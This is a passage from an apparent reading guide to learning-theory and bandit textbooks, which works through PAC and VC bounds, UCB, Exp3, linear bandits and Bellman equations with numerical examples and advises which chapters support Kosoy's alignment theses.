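The union bound is necessary because the learner chooses its rule after seeing the data, and Hoeffding's inequality holds only for a rule fixed in advance. The union bound adds relatively few examples. For the same accuracy, a single fixed rule would need 738 examples and a million rules would need 3,501. Higher accuracy increases the sample size more. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the learner needs 991 examples if realizability holds and about 212,000 if it does not. Under realizability a single mistake rules out a hypothesis, whereas the agnostic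 learner has to estimate error rates precisely enough to tell good rules from slightly worse ones.

Many proofs in the bandit text and the RL monograph have the same two steps. The main difference is that Hoeffding's inequality, in this form, requires independent examples, so Kosoy's thesis needs the Azuma–Hoeffding version.

### Why the learner needs a restricted class

Chapter 5 proves that no learner succeeds on every problem. For any learning algorithm and any sample size $m$ below half the number of possible inputs, there is a distribution on which some rule makes no mistakes but the algorithm, with probability at least 1/7, has an error of at least 1/8. The proof of this "no-free-lunch" theorem takes $2m$ equally likely inputs and considers every possible labelling. The learner sees at most half of the inputs. For each labelling and each unseen input, another labelling differs only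 on that input and would give the learner the same sample. Averaged over all labellings, the learner is wrong on half of the unseen inputs, so its average error is at least 1/4.

A guarantee therefore has to refer to a restricted class of rules, and choosing the class involves a trade-off. The learner's error is the sum of the approximation error, which is the error of the best rule in the class, and the estimation error, which is how much worse the learner's chosen rule is. Suppose the best of the 1,000 cutoffs has an error of 0.02, and the best of a coarser set of 10 has an error of 0.08. With 100 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the finite-class bound guarantees an error of at most 0.43 for the coarse set and 0.48 for the full set. With 1,000 examples, the guarantees are 0.19 and 0.17, so the full set now has the better guarantee.

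### VC dimension

The finite-class bound is useless for infinite classes and can be loose for finite ones. For cutoff rules, a direct argument in chapter 6 shows that $\ln(2/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough under realizability. This bound gives 37 examples instead of 100, and it holds even if the cutoff can be any real number.

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension explains why. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Cutoff rules can give a single papaya either label. But with two papayas of different softness, no cutoff rule calls the harder one tasty and the softer one not, so the VC dimension is 1. Intervals have dimension 2. Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 4. They can't label five points in every possible way, because a rectangle that contains the leftmost, rightmost, highest and lowest points also contains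 the fifth. The dimension often equals the number of parameters, but a family of sine-based rules with one parameter has infinite VC dimension.

The central theorem of part I is that a class of rules with two possible labels is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension $d$ is finite. The agnostic sample size then grows as $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon^2$. The proof compares the sample of $m$ inputs with an imaginary second sample of the same size, so that only the labellings of $2m$ inputs matter, and applies a union bound over those labellings. It bounds their number with Sauer's lemma, by which a class of dimension $d$ can label $m$ inputs in at most about $(em/d)^d$ ways once $m$ exceeds $d+1$. Cutoff rules, for instance, can label 20 different scores in only 21 of more than a million possible ways.

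This theorem is more useful for showing how the required sample size scales than for calculating it. The version with the rate above leaves its constants unspecified. The proof in chapter 6 gives explicit constants, but for agnostic learning of rectangles with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ they lead to about 664 million examples. Rounding the four sides of the rectangle to 64-bit numbers and using the finite-class bound gives about 36,000. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David say that their explicit bound is not the tightest possible, and they leave the sharper proof to chapter 28. The chapter 6 proof also has a slip in the free online copy. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to variables between −1 and 1 but uses the exponent $-2m\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the deviation; the correct exponent is $-m\rho^2/2$. The slip doesn't affect the rate.

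### Nonuniform learnability

PAC learning requires one sample size that works for every classifier in the class. Chapter 7 relaxes this to nonuniform learnability, which lets the sample size depend on the classifier the learner has to match. The class of all polynomial classifiers on the real line has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable, but it is nonuniformly learnable because the polynomial classifiers of each fixed degree form a class of finite VC dimension. A class of binary classifiers is nonuniformly learnable exactly when it is a countable union of agnostic PAC learnable classes.

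The method is to divide the failure probability $\delta$ unequally among the hypotheses before applying the union bound. If each hypothesis $h$ has a description of $|h|$ bits, and no description is the beginning of another, then the weights $2^{-|h|}$ add up to at most 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis then satisfies

$$\text{true error} \;\leq\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{|h| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

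With 10,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the last term is 0.07 for a program of 100 bits and 0.22 for one of 1,000 bits. This justifies preferring short explanations, but only in a limited sense, because the description language is arbitrary and someone could design one in which a favourite hypothesis is short. The bound holds as long as they choose the language before seeing the data.

Minimax and gap-dependent bounds on regret differ in a similar way, since only the gap-dependent kind may vary with the environment.

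### Online learning

In chapter 21, the learner predicts whether each papaya is tasty, then tastes it, and tries to make few mistakes overall. The papayas need not come from any distribution, and an adversary may choose them in response to earlier predictions. The learner gets full feedback, because once it knows a papaya's label, it knows whether each rule would have predicted it correctly.

We again assume realizability. A learner that follows any rule consistent with past examples did well in the PAC model, but here it can make 999 mistakes. For example, if no papaya is tasty and the learner always follows the lowest cutoff not yet ruled out, an adversary can show scores 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 999, and the learner will be wrong each time.

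The Halving algorithm instead takes a majority vote of the rules that are still consistent, so every mistake eliminates at least half of them. Ten mistakes would leave fewer than one of the 1,000 rules, but the true rule always survives, so Halving makes at most 9 mistakes. This bound holds for any number of rounds, but the mistakes may come late. Under the PAC guarantee, the learner has a low error rate with high probability after 100 examples, but it may keep making mistakes at that rate forever.

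The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on any learner while some rule in the class still fits all the labels. For the 1,000 cutoffs it is 9, because the adversary can keep showing the middle of the remaining range and contradicting the learner. With real-valued cutoffs, the adversary can do this forever, so the Littlestone dimension is infinite even though the VC dimension is 1. Online learning can therefore be impossible where learning from a fixed distribution takes 37 examples. The "standard optimal algorithm" in the worst case makes exactly as many mistakes as the Littlestone dimension. It predicts whichever label is consistent with the set of remaining rules that has the larger Littlestone dimension. *Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice* (2023) develops weighted and probabilistic variants of this algorithm.

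If no rule is always right, the learner is compared with the best single rule in hindsight, and it has to randomize. An adversary that can predict the learner's answer can contradict it in every round. One of the two rules "always tasty" and "never tasty" is right at least half the time, so the learner's regret against the better one is at least half the number of rounds. Randomizing helps because the adversary must fix the label before it sees the learner's random draw.

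The weighted-majority algorithm gives each of $d$ rules a weight of 1 and follows a rule with probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies the weight of every rule that was wrong by $e^{-\eta}$. Over $T$ rounds, with $\eta = \sqrt{2\ln d/T}$, expected regret is at most $\sqrt{2T\ln d}$. For 1,000 rules and 10,000 rounds, each mistake reduces a rule's weight by about 3.6%, and the bound is about 372. If the best rule makes 1,500 mistakes, the learner's expected number of mistakes is at most about 1,872.

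The proof follows the total weight. In each round its logarithm falls by at least $\eta$ times the learner's expected loss, minus a correction of $\eta^2/2$. But the total can never be smaller than the weight of the best rule, which is $e^{-\eta L}$ if that rule makes $L$ mistakes. Together these facts give

$$\text{expected regret} \;\leq\; \frac{\ln d}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{2},$$

and in the example both terms are about 186. The theorem assumes $T > 2\ln d$, which is exactly the condition for the bound not to be vacuous. Here that takes only 14 rounds.

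For infinite classes, the rules that vote must be built from guesses about when the standard optimal algorithm will err. The resulting regret bound grows as $\sqrt{T}$ times the square root of the Littlestone dimension, up to a logarithmic factor. In a bandit problem, the minimax rate depends on the square root of the number of options rather than the square root of that number's logarithm.

### What to read and what to skip

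Chapters 2 to 7 and sections 21.1 and 21.2 cover everything above. Neither of the book's course plans suits a reader preparing for regret theory, because the introductory plan omits chapter 21 and the advanced plan leaves it until the last week.

Chapter 8, on running time, can wait. It explains why learning can be impractical even when the required sample is small. A search through all 1,000-bit programs, for instance, needs few examples but around $2^{1000}$ steps. The chapter matters mainly to readers interested in whether robust agents are feasible to compute.

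The regret theorems don't depend on part II, which covers particular methods such as support vector machines, decision trees and neural networks. But its chapters on convex optimization (12 and 14) help with the rest of chapter 21. The remaining chapters of part III, on topics such as clustering and dimensionality reduction, are unnecessary. A reader who wants to check Appel and Kosoy's proofs needs the definition of covering numbers in section 27.1, and can leave the rest of part IV for later. Section numbers are safer than page numbers because chapter 3 begins on page 22 of the printed edition but on page 43 of the free copy.

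Readers who can already derive the figures of 2,120 and 372 can skip the book. Readers who only want to follow the theorems on stochastic bandits can also skip it, because the bandit text proves the concentration inequalities it needs.

The exercises are good practice for checking proofs. One in chapter 2 leads the reader through a proof that $4\ln(4/\delta)/\varepsilon$ examples are enough to learn rectangles under realizability, or 176 for the values used here. In others, the reader finds a class on which Halving's bound is tight, or proves that the sine-based rules have infinite VC dimension. Many have hints, asterisks mark the harder ones, and there is a solution manual. But most exercises in part I are proofs, so readers who want to practise spotting vacuous bounds have to supply their own numbers. There are also misprints. Exercise 6 of chapter 7 has the reader list the elements of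 a countable set in order of increasing probability. The order should be decreasing, because an increasing list is impossible if the set is infinite.

### Alternatives

Kearns and Vazirani's *An Introduction to Computational Learning Theory* (1994) is shorter and focuses more on running time. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David refer to it for proofs that some classes are infeasible to learn even though few examples would suffice. It is too old to replace their book here, and too narrow, since it has no chapter on regret. Chapter 8 is worth reading separately, and Kosoy's list singles it out. In that chapter, a learner works out the structure of a finite machine by trying inputs and watching the outputs, which is closer to an agent's situation than anything in part I of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book.

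For online learning alone, *Online Learning and Online Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, 2012) gives a fuller account than chapter 21, including finite classes, expert advice and the standard optimal algorithm.

Tong Zhang's *Mathematical Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2023) may better suit readers comfortable with graduate probability who want to check or extend proofs. It covers concentration inequalities for data that depend on earlier data, minimax lower bounds, online learning, bandits and reinforcement learning in a single notation. It is much denser, so Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's book remains the better introduction.

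## Bandits from Lattimore and Szepesvári

A learner with full feedback can compare all its options after every round, but a bandit learner has to pull arms that look inferior to get that information, and it can lose reward by doing so. *Bandit Algorithms* is about keeping this loss small. The algorithm in Kosoy's thesis is modeled on the UCB rule from chapter 7 of the book.

### The book and its free copy

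The printed book has 536 pages and 38 chapters in eight parts. Part I (chapters 1–5) introduces bandit problems and the probability theory they need. Part II (6–10) covers stochastic bandits with finitely many arms, part III (11–12) adversarial bandits with finitely many arms, and part IV (13–17) lower bounds. Part V (18–25) covers contextual and linear bandits, and part VI (26–29) adversarial linear bandits. Part VII (30–36) covers other topics, including Bayesian methods, and part VIII (37–38) covers problems beyond bandits.

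Lattimore and Szepesvári expect readers to know basic analysis, calculus and some linear algebra. They use the notation of measure-theoretic probability, which chapter 2 introduces, but no deep results from it. They think most chapters should take an afternoon to read, which seems fair for following the theorems but optimistic for checking the proofs. A kangaroo symbol marks material that a first-time or well-prepared reader can skip.

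Szepesvári offers a free PDF on his *Books* page, with the publisher's agreement. Older drafts still circulate, and their chapter numbers differ from the print edition's near the end. For example, Thompson sampling is chapter 35 of 37 in the 2018 draft and chapter 36 in print.

The book has more than 350 exercises, including proofs and simulations, and many have solutions. In one from chapter 6, the reader plots the average regret of a simple algorithm, then its variance, and decides whether the variance is a fair summary of how regret is distributed.

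### From a fixed test period to UCB

The simple algorithm is explore-then-commit, which pulls each arm $m$ times and then stays with the one that has the best average. Suppose there are two arms whose expected rewards differ by 0.5, the noise is normal with standard deviation 1, and the horizon is 10,000 rounds. The formula in chapter 6 then gives $m = 104$, and regret is at most about 60. But the formula uses the gap between the expected rewards, which the agent doesn't know. If the gap is really 0.1, an agent that pulls each arm 104 times has a 24% chance of committing to the worse arm. When the gap is unknown, the best $m$ chosen in advance guarantees only that regret grows no faster than $N^{2/3}$, where $N$ is the horizon.

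UCB decides how long to test each arm as it goes along. It first pulls every arm once. After that, it always pulls the arm with the highest index,

$$\hat\mu_i + 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T_i}},$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ is the average payoff of arm $i$ so far and $T_i$ is the number of times the agent has pulled it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. With $N = 10{,}000$ it is 6.1 after one pull, 0.61 after 100 and 0.25 after 590. An arm therefore has a high index if it has paid well or if the agent has rarely tried it.

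The analysis assumes 1-subgaussian noise, which roughly means that extreme values are no more likely than under a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Rewards between −1 and 1 always satisfy this.

### The proof of the UCB bound

The gap $\Delta_i$ of an arm is the difference between the best arm's expected reward and its own. Each pull of arm $i$ costs $\Delta_i$ on average, so expected regret is

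$$R_N = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \mathbb{E}[T_i(N)],$$

where $T_i(N)$ is the total number of pulls of arm $i$. It is enough to show that the agent rarely pulls bad arms. Take ten arms, 10,000 rounds, and a gap of 0.5 for each of the nine bad arms.

**The confidence intervals hold.** For a fixed number of pulls $s$, the average of an arm's payoffs differs from its true mean by $2\sqrt{\ln N/s}$ or more with probability at most $2/N^2$. But the number of times the agent pulls an arm depends on the payoffs. For instance, if the agent drops an arm after a run of low payoffs, the arm's average stays too low. In the proof, each arm therefore has a stack of $N$ payoffs drawn in advance, and the agent takes the next one at every pull. The interval then has to hold for the first $s$ payoffs in the stack, for every $s$ from 1 to $N$. By the union bound over ten arms and 10,000 values of $s$, the probability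 that any interval fails is at most $2k/N = 0.002$.

**The agent pulls a bad arm only a limited number of times.** Suppose all the intervals hold. The best arm's index is then at least its true mean $\mu^*$. The index of a bad arm is at most its true mean plus twice the bonus, since the average can be too high by one bonus and the rule adds another. The agent pulls the bad arm only if its index is at least as high as the best arm's, which requires

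$$\mu_i + 4\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{T_i}} \;\geq\; \mu^*, \qquad\text{or}\qquad T_i \leq \frac{16 \ln N}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

In the example the limit is 589.5, so the agent pulls each bad arm at most 590 times.

Nine bad arms, each pulled 590 times with a regret of 0.5 per pull, contribute 2,655. If some interval fails, regret can reach 5,000, but the probability of this is at most 0.002, so it adds at most 10 to the expected regret. The total is therefore at most 2,665.

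Lattimore and Szepesvári economize on the first step. The argument needs the best arm's index never to fall below its mean, but for a bad arm it needs only one upper limit, at the number of pulls where the bonus has shrunk to half the gap. Their result is

$$R_N \leq 3\sum_i \Delta_i + \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i > 0} \frac{16 \ln N}{\Delta_i},$$

or 2,666 in the example.

This bound is useless when a gap is tiny, because it divides by the gap. But an arm that is only slightly worse than the best one adds little regret per pull. The minimax bound follows from treating small and large gaps separately. Arms with gaps below some cutoff $\Delta$ add at most $N\Delta$ to the regret in total, and the others add at most $16k\ln N/\Delta$ plus the small first term. $N\Delta$ and $16k\ln N/\Delta$ are equal at $\Delta = 4\sqrt{k \ln N/N}$, which is 0.38 in the example. Each is then 3,839, and their sum is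 $8\sqrt{kN\ln N}$.

### The UCB bounds in numbers

Kosoy quotes the minimax bound as $8\sqrt{kN\ln N} + 3k$. For ten arms and 10,000 rounds it gives about 7,700, where the largest possible regret is 20,000. Below about 1,160 rounds, the bound exceeds the largest possible regret. The gap-dependent version, $16k\ln N/g + 3k$, gives about 2,980 for a gap of 0.5. If all nine bad arms have that gap, regret can't exceed 5,000, and an agent that pulls arms at random has a regret of 4,500. The gap-dependent bound is therefore of some use for this machine, but the minimax bound is not.

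The last term in Kosoy's version is a good test for someone who wants to check proofs. In the book this term is three times the sum of the gaps, and in the thesis it is three times the number of arms. With rewards between −1 and 1, a gap can be as large as 2, so for ten arms the book's term can reach 54, while the thesis's is 30. The thesis's figure at 10,000 rounds is still correct, because the book's main term counts ten arms although at most nine can be bad. Counting nine gives 7,284 + 54 = 7,338, which is below 7,700.

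The bound can be rescaled for the three levers that pay 1 with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. Payoffs between 0 and 1 vary half as much as the original bound allows, so the agent can halve the bonus, and the main term falls from $16\ln N/\Delta_i$ to $4\ln N/\Delta_i$. Over 1,000 rounds the bound is 118. An agent that tries each lever once and then stays with one that paid has a regret of about 191, so UCB is certain to do better. Over 100 rounds the bound is 80, which is uninformative because regret cannot exceed 60.

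Bounds of this kind are usually far above actual regret. Lattimore and Szepesvári simulate UCB with two arms, 1,000 rounds and normal noise, and the vertical axis of their regret plot ends at 100. The minimax bound for that case is about 940.

### Exp3

UCB is deterministic apart from ties, so an adversary who knows the algorithm can predict its choices and make it lose. Chapter 11 introduces Exp3, which adapts the weighted-majority algorithm to bandit feedback, with arms in place of rules.

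Weighted majority needs the loss of every arm, and Exp3 sees only one. It therefore estimates the others. If the agent pulls an arm with probability 0.1 and loses 1, it records a loss of 1/0.1 = 10 for that arm and 0 for all the rest. Averaged over the agent's random choice, the estimate for the arm is 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is correct. The estimates are noisy, though, and the noise multiplies the second term of the weighted-majority bound by the number of arms. For losses between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

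$$\frac{\ln k}{\eta} + \frac{\eta N k}{2} = \sqrt{2Nk\ln k} \qquad\text{for}\quad \eta = \sqrt{\frac{2\ln k}{Nk}},$$

which is also the form that appears on the authors' blog, Bandit Algorithms. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds it is 679, compared with 215 under full feedback.

For rewards between −1 and 1, the bound doubles to 1,357. A stochastic bandit is a special case of an adversarial one, so this bound also applies to the machine from the UCB example, and it is much lower than 7,700. The table compares the bounds for ten arms.

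| Rounds | Largest possible regret | UCB, minimax | UCB, gap 0.5 | Exp3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 2,133 (vacuous) | 2,240 (vacuous) | 429 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 7,708 | 2,977 | 1,357 |
| 100,000 | 200,000 | 27,175 | 3,714 | 4,292 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 94,061 | 4,451 | 13,572 |

UCB's advantage appears in the long run, so the first two rows don't show it. Its gap-dependent bound grows with the logarithm of $N$, while the bound for Exp3 grows with the square root of $N$. With a gap of 0.5, the two bounds cross at about 70,000 rounds.

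### Linear bandits and the ellipsoid

All these bounds grow with the number of arms, so they give no guarantee when there are infinitely many. In a linear bandit, each arm is a vector $a$ of $D$ features, and its expected reward is $a^\top\theta$, where $\theta$ is an unknown vector. All arms share $\theta$, so pulling one arm gives information about others.

UCB keeps a separate interval for each arm. The linear version keeps a single region of plausible values for $\theta$. After pulls $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, the agent computes

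$$V = I + \sum_s a_s a_s^\top, \qquad \hat\theta = V^{-1}\sum_s r_s a_s,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\hat\theta$ is essentially the least-squares estimate of $\theta$. The plausible values are those with $(\theta - \hat\theta)^\top V (\theta - \hat\theta) \leq \beta$. They form an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$, which is narrow in directions the agent has explored well and wide in the others. The agent then pulls the arm with the highest reward under any plausible $\theta$. This is the arm that maximizes

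$$a^\top\hat\theta + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sqrt{a^\top V^{-1} a}.$$

Again the first term is an estimate and the second a bonus. Suppose there are two features, and the agent has pulled the arm (1, 0) a hundred times and the arm (0, 1) four times. Then $V$ is diagonal with entries 101 and 5. The bonus is $0.10\sqrt\beta$ for the first arm and $0.45\sqrt\beta$ for the second. For the arm (0.6, 0.8), which the agent has never pulled, the bonus is $0.36\sqrt\beta$, so the agent is less uncertain about this arm than about the second, which it has pulled four times.

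The regret proof also resembles the one for UCB. If the true $\theta$ is in the ellipsoid, the regret in each round is at most twice the bonus of the chosen arm. The rest of the proof bounds the sum of the bonuses. Every pull multiplies the determinant of $V$ by $1 + a^\top V^{-1}a$, so a pull with a large bonus increases the determinant a lot. But if all arms have length at most 1, the determinant can't exceed $(1 + N/D)^D$ after $N$ rounds, so large bonuses must be rare. This argument replaces the step in UCB's proof that counts the pulls of each bad arm. Kosoy's volume argument for credal sets plays a similar role.

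### A bound that stays vacuous for 124 million rounds

With rewards between −1 and 1, the largest possible regret over $N$ rounds is $2N$. The thesis's bound for stochastic linear bandits, $D\sqrt{3072\,N(\ln N)^3} + 2$, is below this only when $N$ exceeds about $768\,D^2(\ln N)^3$. For $D = 5$, that takes about 124 million rounds, or nearly four years at one decision per second. The bound falls to a tenth of the largest possible regret only after about 27 billion rounds.

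Kosoy also quotes a gap-dependent version, $3072\,D^2(\ln N)^3/g + 2$. With a gap of 0.5, it is vacuous for even longer, about 640 million rounds. If the arms form a ball, the gap is zero, because there are other arms arbitrarily close in reward to the best one.

The difficulty comes mostly from the size of the ellipsoid, not from linear bandits themselves. In the version that the thesis describes, $\sqrt\beta$ is about 404 after 10,000 rounds with $D = 5$. If the arms fill a ball of radius 1, an ellipsoid that large still contains every $\theta$ compatible with the range of the rewards, so the agent has ruled out none of them.

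Chapter 20 of the bandit text derives a much smaller ellipsoid. For arms and $\theta$ of length at most 1, its technique (the method of mixtures) gives

$$\sqrt\beta = 1 + \sqrt{2\ln N + D\ln(1 + N/D)},$$

which is 8.5 in the same example. Combined with the determinant argument, this leads to a regret bound of $\sqrt{8\beta N D\ln(1+N/D)} + 2$, and for $D = 5$ that bound stops being vacuous after about 4,500 rounds. The problem is the same and so is the principle of the algorithm, but the threshold is more than 27,000 times lower. For comparison, the adversarial bound in Theorem 27.3 takes about 470 rounds in dimension 5.

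A constant in a regret bound therefore mostly reflects how carefully someone did the proof. A reader who cares only about the rate can ignore it, but one whose argument depends on how much an agent learns in a realistic time has to put in numbers. If the resulting bound is vacuous, it is no evidence either way. Kosoy's main theorem doesn't allow this calculation when stated with $\tilde O$.

### Where optimism fails

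Lattimore and Szepesvári warn in the notes to chapter 7 that optimism isn't a universal principle. It works well when each action reveals its own value and nothing about the values of other actions. If an action doesn't reveal its own value, an optimistic agent may not even achieve sublinear regret. If actions reveal the values of others, the agent can miss chances to learn at little loss of reward. For example, an eleventh lever might never pay but display the number of the best lever, so that one pull would end the learning problem. If that lever is known never to pay, an optimistic agent won't pull it as long as some other lever might pay more than 0.

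A milder version of this problem already arises in linear bandits (section 25.2). The problem is one motivation for the decision-estimation coefficient, because the coefficient compares an action's regret with the information the action provides.

### The parts that Kosoy's list leaves out

The four parts on Kosoy's *learning theoretic agenda reading list* (II, III, V and VIII) take up 217 of the book's 483 pages of main text. Newcomers also need chapters 4 and 5 from part I, for the definition of regret and the concentration inequalities.

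Part IV is the most serious omission, because a lower bound is needed to show that no algorithm can do much better than a given upper bound. The basic argument compares two bandit machines that are hard to tell apart. Suppose the first machine has ten arms, one with an expected reward of 0.015 and nine with 0, and the noise is normal with standard deviation 1. In 10,000 rounds, any policy must pull at least one of the nine no more than 1,111 times on average. The second machine is the same except that this arm's expected reward is 0.03, which makes it the best. The relative entropy between the records that the two machines produce, a measure of how easily data can tell them apart, is at most $1{,}111 \times 0.03^2/2 = 0.5$. Consider the probability that the policy pulls the 0.015 arm in at most half the rounds on the first machine, and the probability that it pulls that arm in more than half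 the rounds on the second. An inequality from chapter 14 implies that these two probabilities add up to at least $\tfrac12 e^{-0.5} \approx 0.30$. In either case the regret is at least 75, so the expected regrets on the two machines add up to at least 22.7, and one of them is at least 11.

Repeating the calculation with $k$ arms and $N$ rounds gives the rate $\sqrt{kN}$. Kosoy's lower bounds need this kind of reasoning, with hypotheses chosen so that the agent can't distinguish them without incurring substantial regret. Chapters 13 to 15 give the background for checking those bounds, and chapter 24 covers the linear case. A reader who only wants to follow the thesis can take the lower bounds as given.

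Chapter 16 is less urgent. It covers lower bounds for a particular machine, of which the best known is the theorem of Lai and Robbins. The lecture slides *Exploration and Exploitation* state it as

$$\lim_{N\to\infty} R_N \;\geq\; \ln N \sum_{i:\,\Delta_i>0} \frac{\Delta_i}{\mathrm{KL}(P_i, P^*)},$$

where KL is the relative entropy between the payoffs of arm $i$ and those of the best arm. The slides apply this to any algorithm, which is too strong, since an agent that always pulls lever 1 has no regret on machines where lever 1 is best. The theorem needs the condition that the algorithm does reasonably well on every machine in the class. For normal noise with standard deviation 1, each term of the sum is $2/\Delta_i$. The UCB bound has $16/\Delta_i$, so it is too large by a factor of eight in the long run, and chapter 8 closes this gap with a better choice of bonus.

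Omitting Part VI is reasonable, because chapter 27 is enough to follow the one theorem the thesis quotes from it. The convex analysis in chapters 26 and 28 is useful for designing algorithms for adversarial problems.

It is harder to decide whether to include the Bayesian chapters. A reader needs to know how the Bayesian agents choose to judge the experiments by Aryal and colleagues, though leaving these chapters out would fit Kosoy's preference for guarantees in each separate environment. An agent using Thompson sampling, for example, draws a payoff probability for each lever from its updated beliefs and pulls the lever with the higher draw. Suppose it starts with a uniform prior on each payoff probability, and one lever has paid in three pulls out of four and the other in one out of two. It will pick the second lever with probability 2/7, so it keeps exploring without an explicit bonus.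 Chapter 34, section 35.1 and the start of chapter 36 cover this. The rest of chapter 35, on optimal stopping and an exact solution called the Gittins index, isn't needed for these papers.

### Which chapters to read

The table sorts the printed chapters by what a reader needs for the alignment papers. "Checking" marks chapters whose proofs a reader should work through. Someone who only wants to follow the papers can read the opening and theorem statements of those chapters.

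| Chapters | Needed for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 4 | Following | Definitions of policy, environment class and regret |
| 2, 3 | Checking | Conditional expectation and martingales, which the proofs for dependent data use |
| 5 | Following | Concentration inequalities behind every upper bound |
| 6 | Following | Shows why a fixed test period isn't enough |
| 7 | Checking | The UCB proof, a model for Kosoy's |
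| 9 | Following | The minimax rate without the logarithm |
| 11 | Following | Adversarial bandits and Exp3 |
| 13–15 | Checking | Techniques for the new lower bounds |
| 18 | Following | Contextual bandits, which Plaut uses |
| 19, 20 | Checking | Optimism with ellipsoids |
| 21 | Checking | Background for the ellipsoid geometry in Kosoy's proof |
| 24 | Checking | Lower bounds for linear bandits |
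| 27 | Following | The adversarial linear bound that Kosoy quotes |
| 34, 36 and section 35.1 | Following | Bayesian regret and Thompson sampling |
| 8, 10 | Optional | Sharper versions of UCB |
| 12, 17 | Optional | Bounds that hold with high probability and not only on average |
| 16, 25 | Optional | Lower bounds for a particular machine |
| 22, 23 | Optional | Linear bandits with finitely many arms or few relevant features |
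| 26, 28, 29 | Optional | Further tools for adversarial linear bandits |
| 30–33 and the rest of 35 | Optional | Topics that the papers don't use |
| 37 | Optional | Problems where the agent may not see its own reward |
| 38 | Optional | MDPs, which the RL monograph treats at greater length |

Section 24.4 covers rewards that are only approximately linear, so it is worth reading for anyone interested in failures of realizability. Chapter 21 of the 2018 draft has a section on John's ellipsoid theorem, which Kosoy's proof uses, but the printed book's table of contents no longer lists that section.

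### Gentler and shorter alternatives

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) assumes only a standard undergraduate algorithms course, though some exposure to probability and machine learning helps. Each of the book's eleven chapters is based on a week of a graduate course, and Slivkins prefers simple proofs to the strongest results. An appendix provides the concentration inequalities. The free revised version from January 2022 adds exercises and corrections.

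Slivkins's book is a better starting point for a reader who finds chapter 2 of the bandit text discouraging. Its first two chapters cover stochastic bandits and lower bounds, and a chapter on repeated games introduces the guaranteed value of a game, which is close to Kosoy's benchmark. The thesis builds on the linear version of UCB, but Slivkins's section on it has no proofs, so a reader who wants to check the thesis will still need chapters 19 and 20 of the bandit text. Slivkins describes the two books as complementary, with Lattimore and Szepesvári's much larger and deeper on several topics.

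Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's 2012 survey is shorter still, at 122 pages. Valko calls it essential reading in *Books & Tutorials*. According to Lattimore and Szepesvári, the minimax bound for UCB that the thesis quotes first appeared in this survey. The survey suits a reader who already knows probability well and wants the main results quickly. Lattimore and Szepesvári's book is better for learning to check proofs, because it explains the steps and has solved exercises.

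Lattimore and Szepesvári have since written a 29-page tutorial, *Sample-Based Planning and Learning with Function Approximation*, for Statistical Science's *Special Issue on Reinforcement Learning* (2025). It covers reinforcement learning in which an agent can't learn about every state separately and has to generalize from a class of functions; it doesn't update the bandit material. One of its main ideas is the eluder dimension, which roughly measures how often an action can still surprise an agent that knows the results of earlier actions. For rewards that are linear in $D$ features, this dimension is about $D$, up to a logarithmic factor. If exactly one of 1,000 arms gives a reward, it is about 1,000, because each failed arm reveals almost nothing about the rest. The tutorial also explains how to plan backwards from the last round with approximate values, and how optimism works in this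 setting. It is a good text to read after the linear bandits of part V and before the RL monograph.

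## Reinforcement learning from Agarwal, Jiang, Kakade and Sun

A bandit learner can try any arm in any round, but an agent in an MDP may have to plan a sequence of actions to reach the state where it can try what it is unsure about. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) explains planning in a known MDP in chapter 1 and exploration of an unknown one in chapter 7. Appel and Kosoy's result on robust MDPs builds on both.

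### An unfinished book

The RL monograph has four parts. Part 1 (chapters 1–5) covers planning and how many samples learning requires. Part 2 (chapters 6–10) covers exploration. Part 3 (chapters 11–14) covers methods that improve a policy by gradient steps, and part 4 (chapters 15–17) covers further topics such as imitation learning. An appendix collects concentration inequalities.

Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019) released an earlier draft without Sun. The copy on the book's website is dated 31 January 2022 and is still labelled a working draft. Section 7.5 contains only the words "to be added", the chapter on MDPs with hidden states is at most two pages long, and a central step of one regret proof is missing because the authors gave it in a lecture. Anyone who cites a theorem by number should also give the draft's date.

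### The Bellman equations

On the machine from the first section, lever 1 pays 0.9 on average but jams the machine for one round. Lever 2 pays 0.5 and lever 3 pays 0.3. The agent now plays forever with a discount factor of 0.99, and it knows all these numbers.

Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. The value of a state, $V^*(s)$, is the highest $Q^*(s,a)$ over all actions. The Bellman optimality equations relate the values of neighbouring states:

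$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward and $s'$ is the next state.

If lever 2 is the best choice, a working machine has a value of $V = 0.5 + 0.99V$, so $V = 50$, and a jammed machine has a value of $0.99 \times 50 = 49.5$. Lever 1 then has a value of $0.9 + 0.99 \times 49.5 = 49.905$ and lever 3 a value of 49.8. Both are below 50, so the equations hold and lever 2 is optimal. Its margin over lever 1 is only 0.095 and depends on the discount factor. If the factor is below 0.8, lever 1 becomes the best choice, because its higher immediate payoff outweighs the lost round.

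Agarwal and colleagues prove that at least one optimal policy depends only on the current state and doesn't randomize. That leaves nine policies to compare for this machine. An MDP with 20 states and four actions has about a trillion, so the agent needs a faster method than trying them all.

### Why value iteration converges

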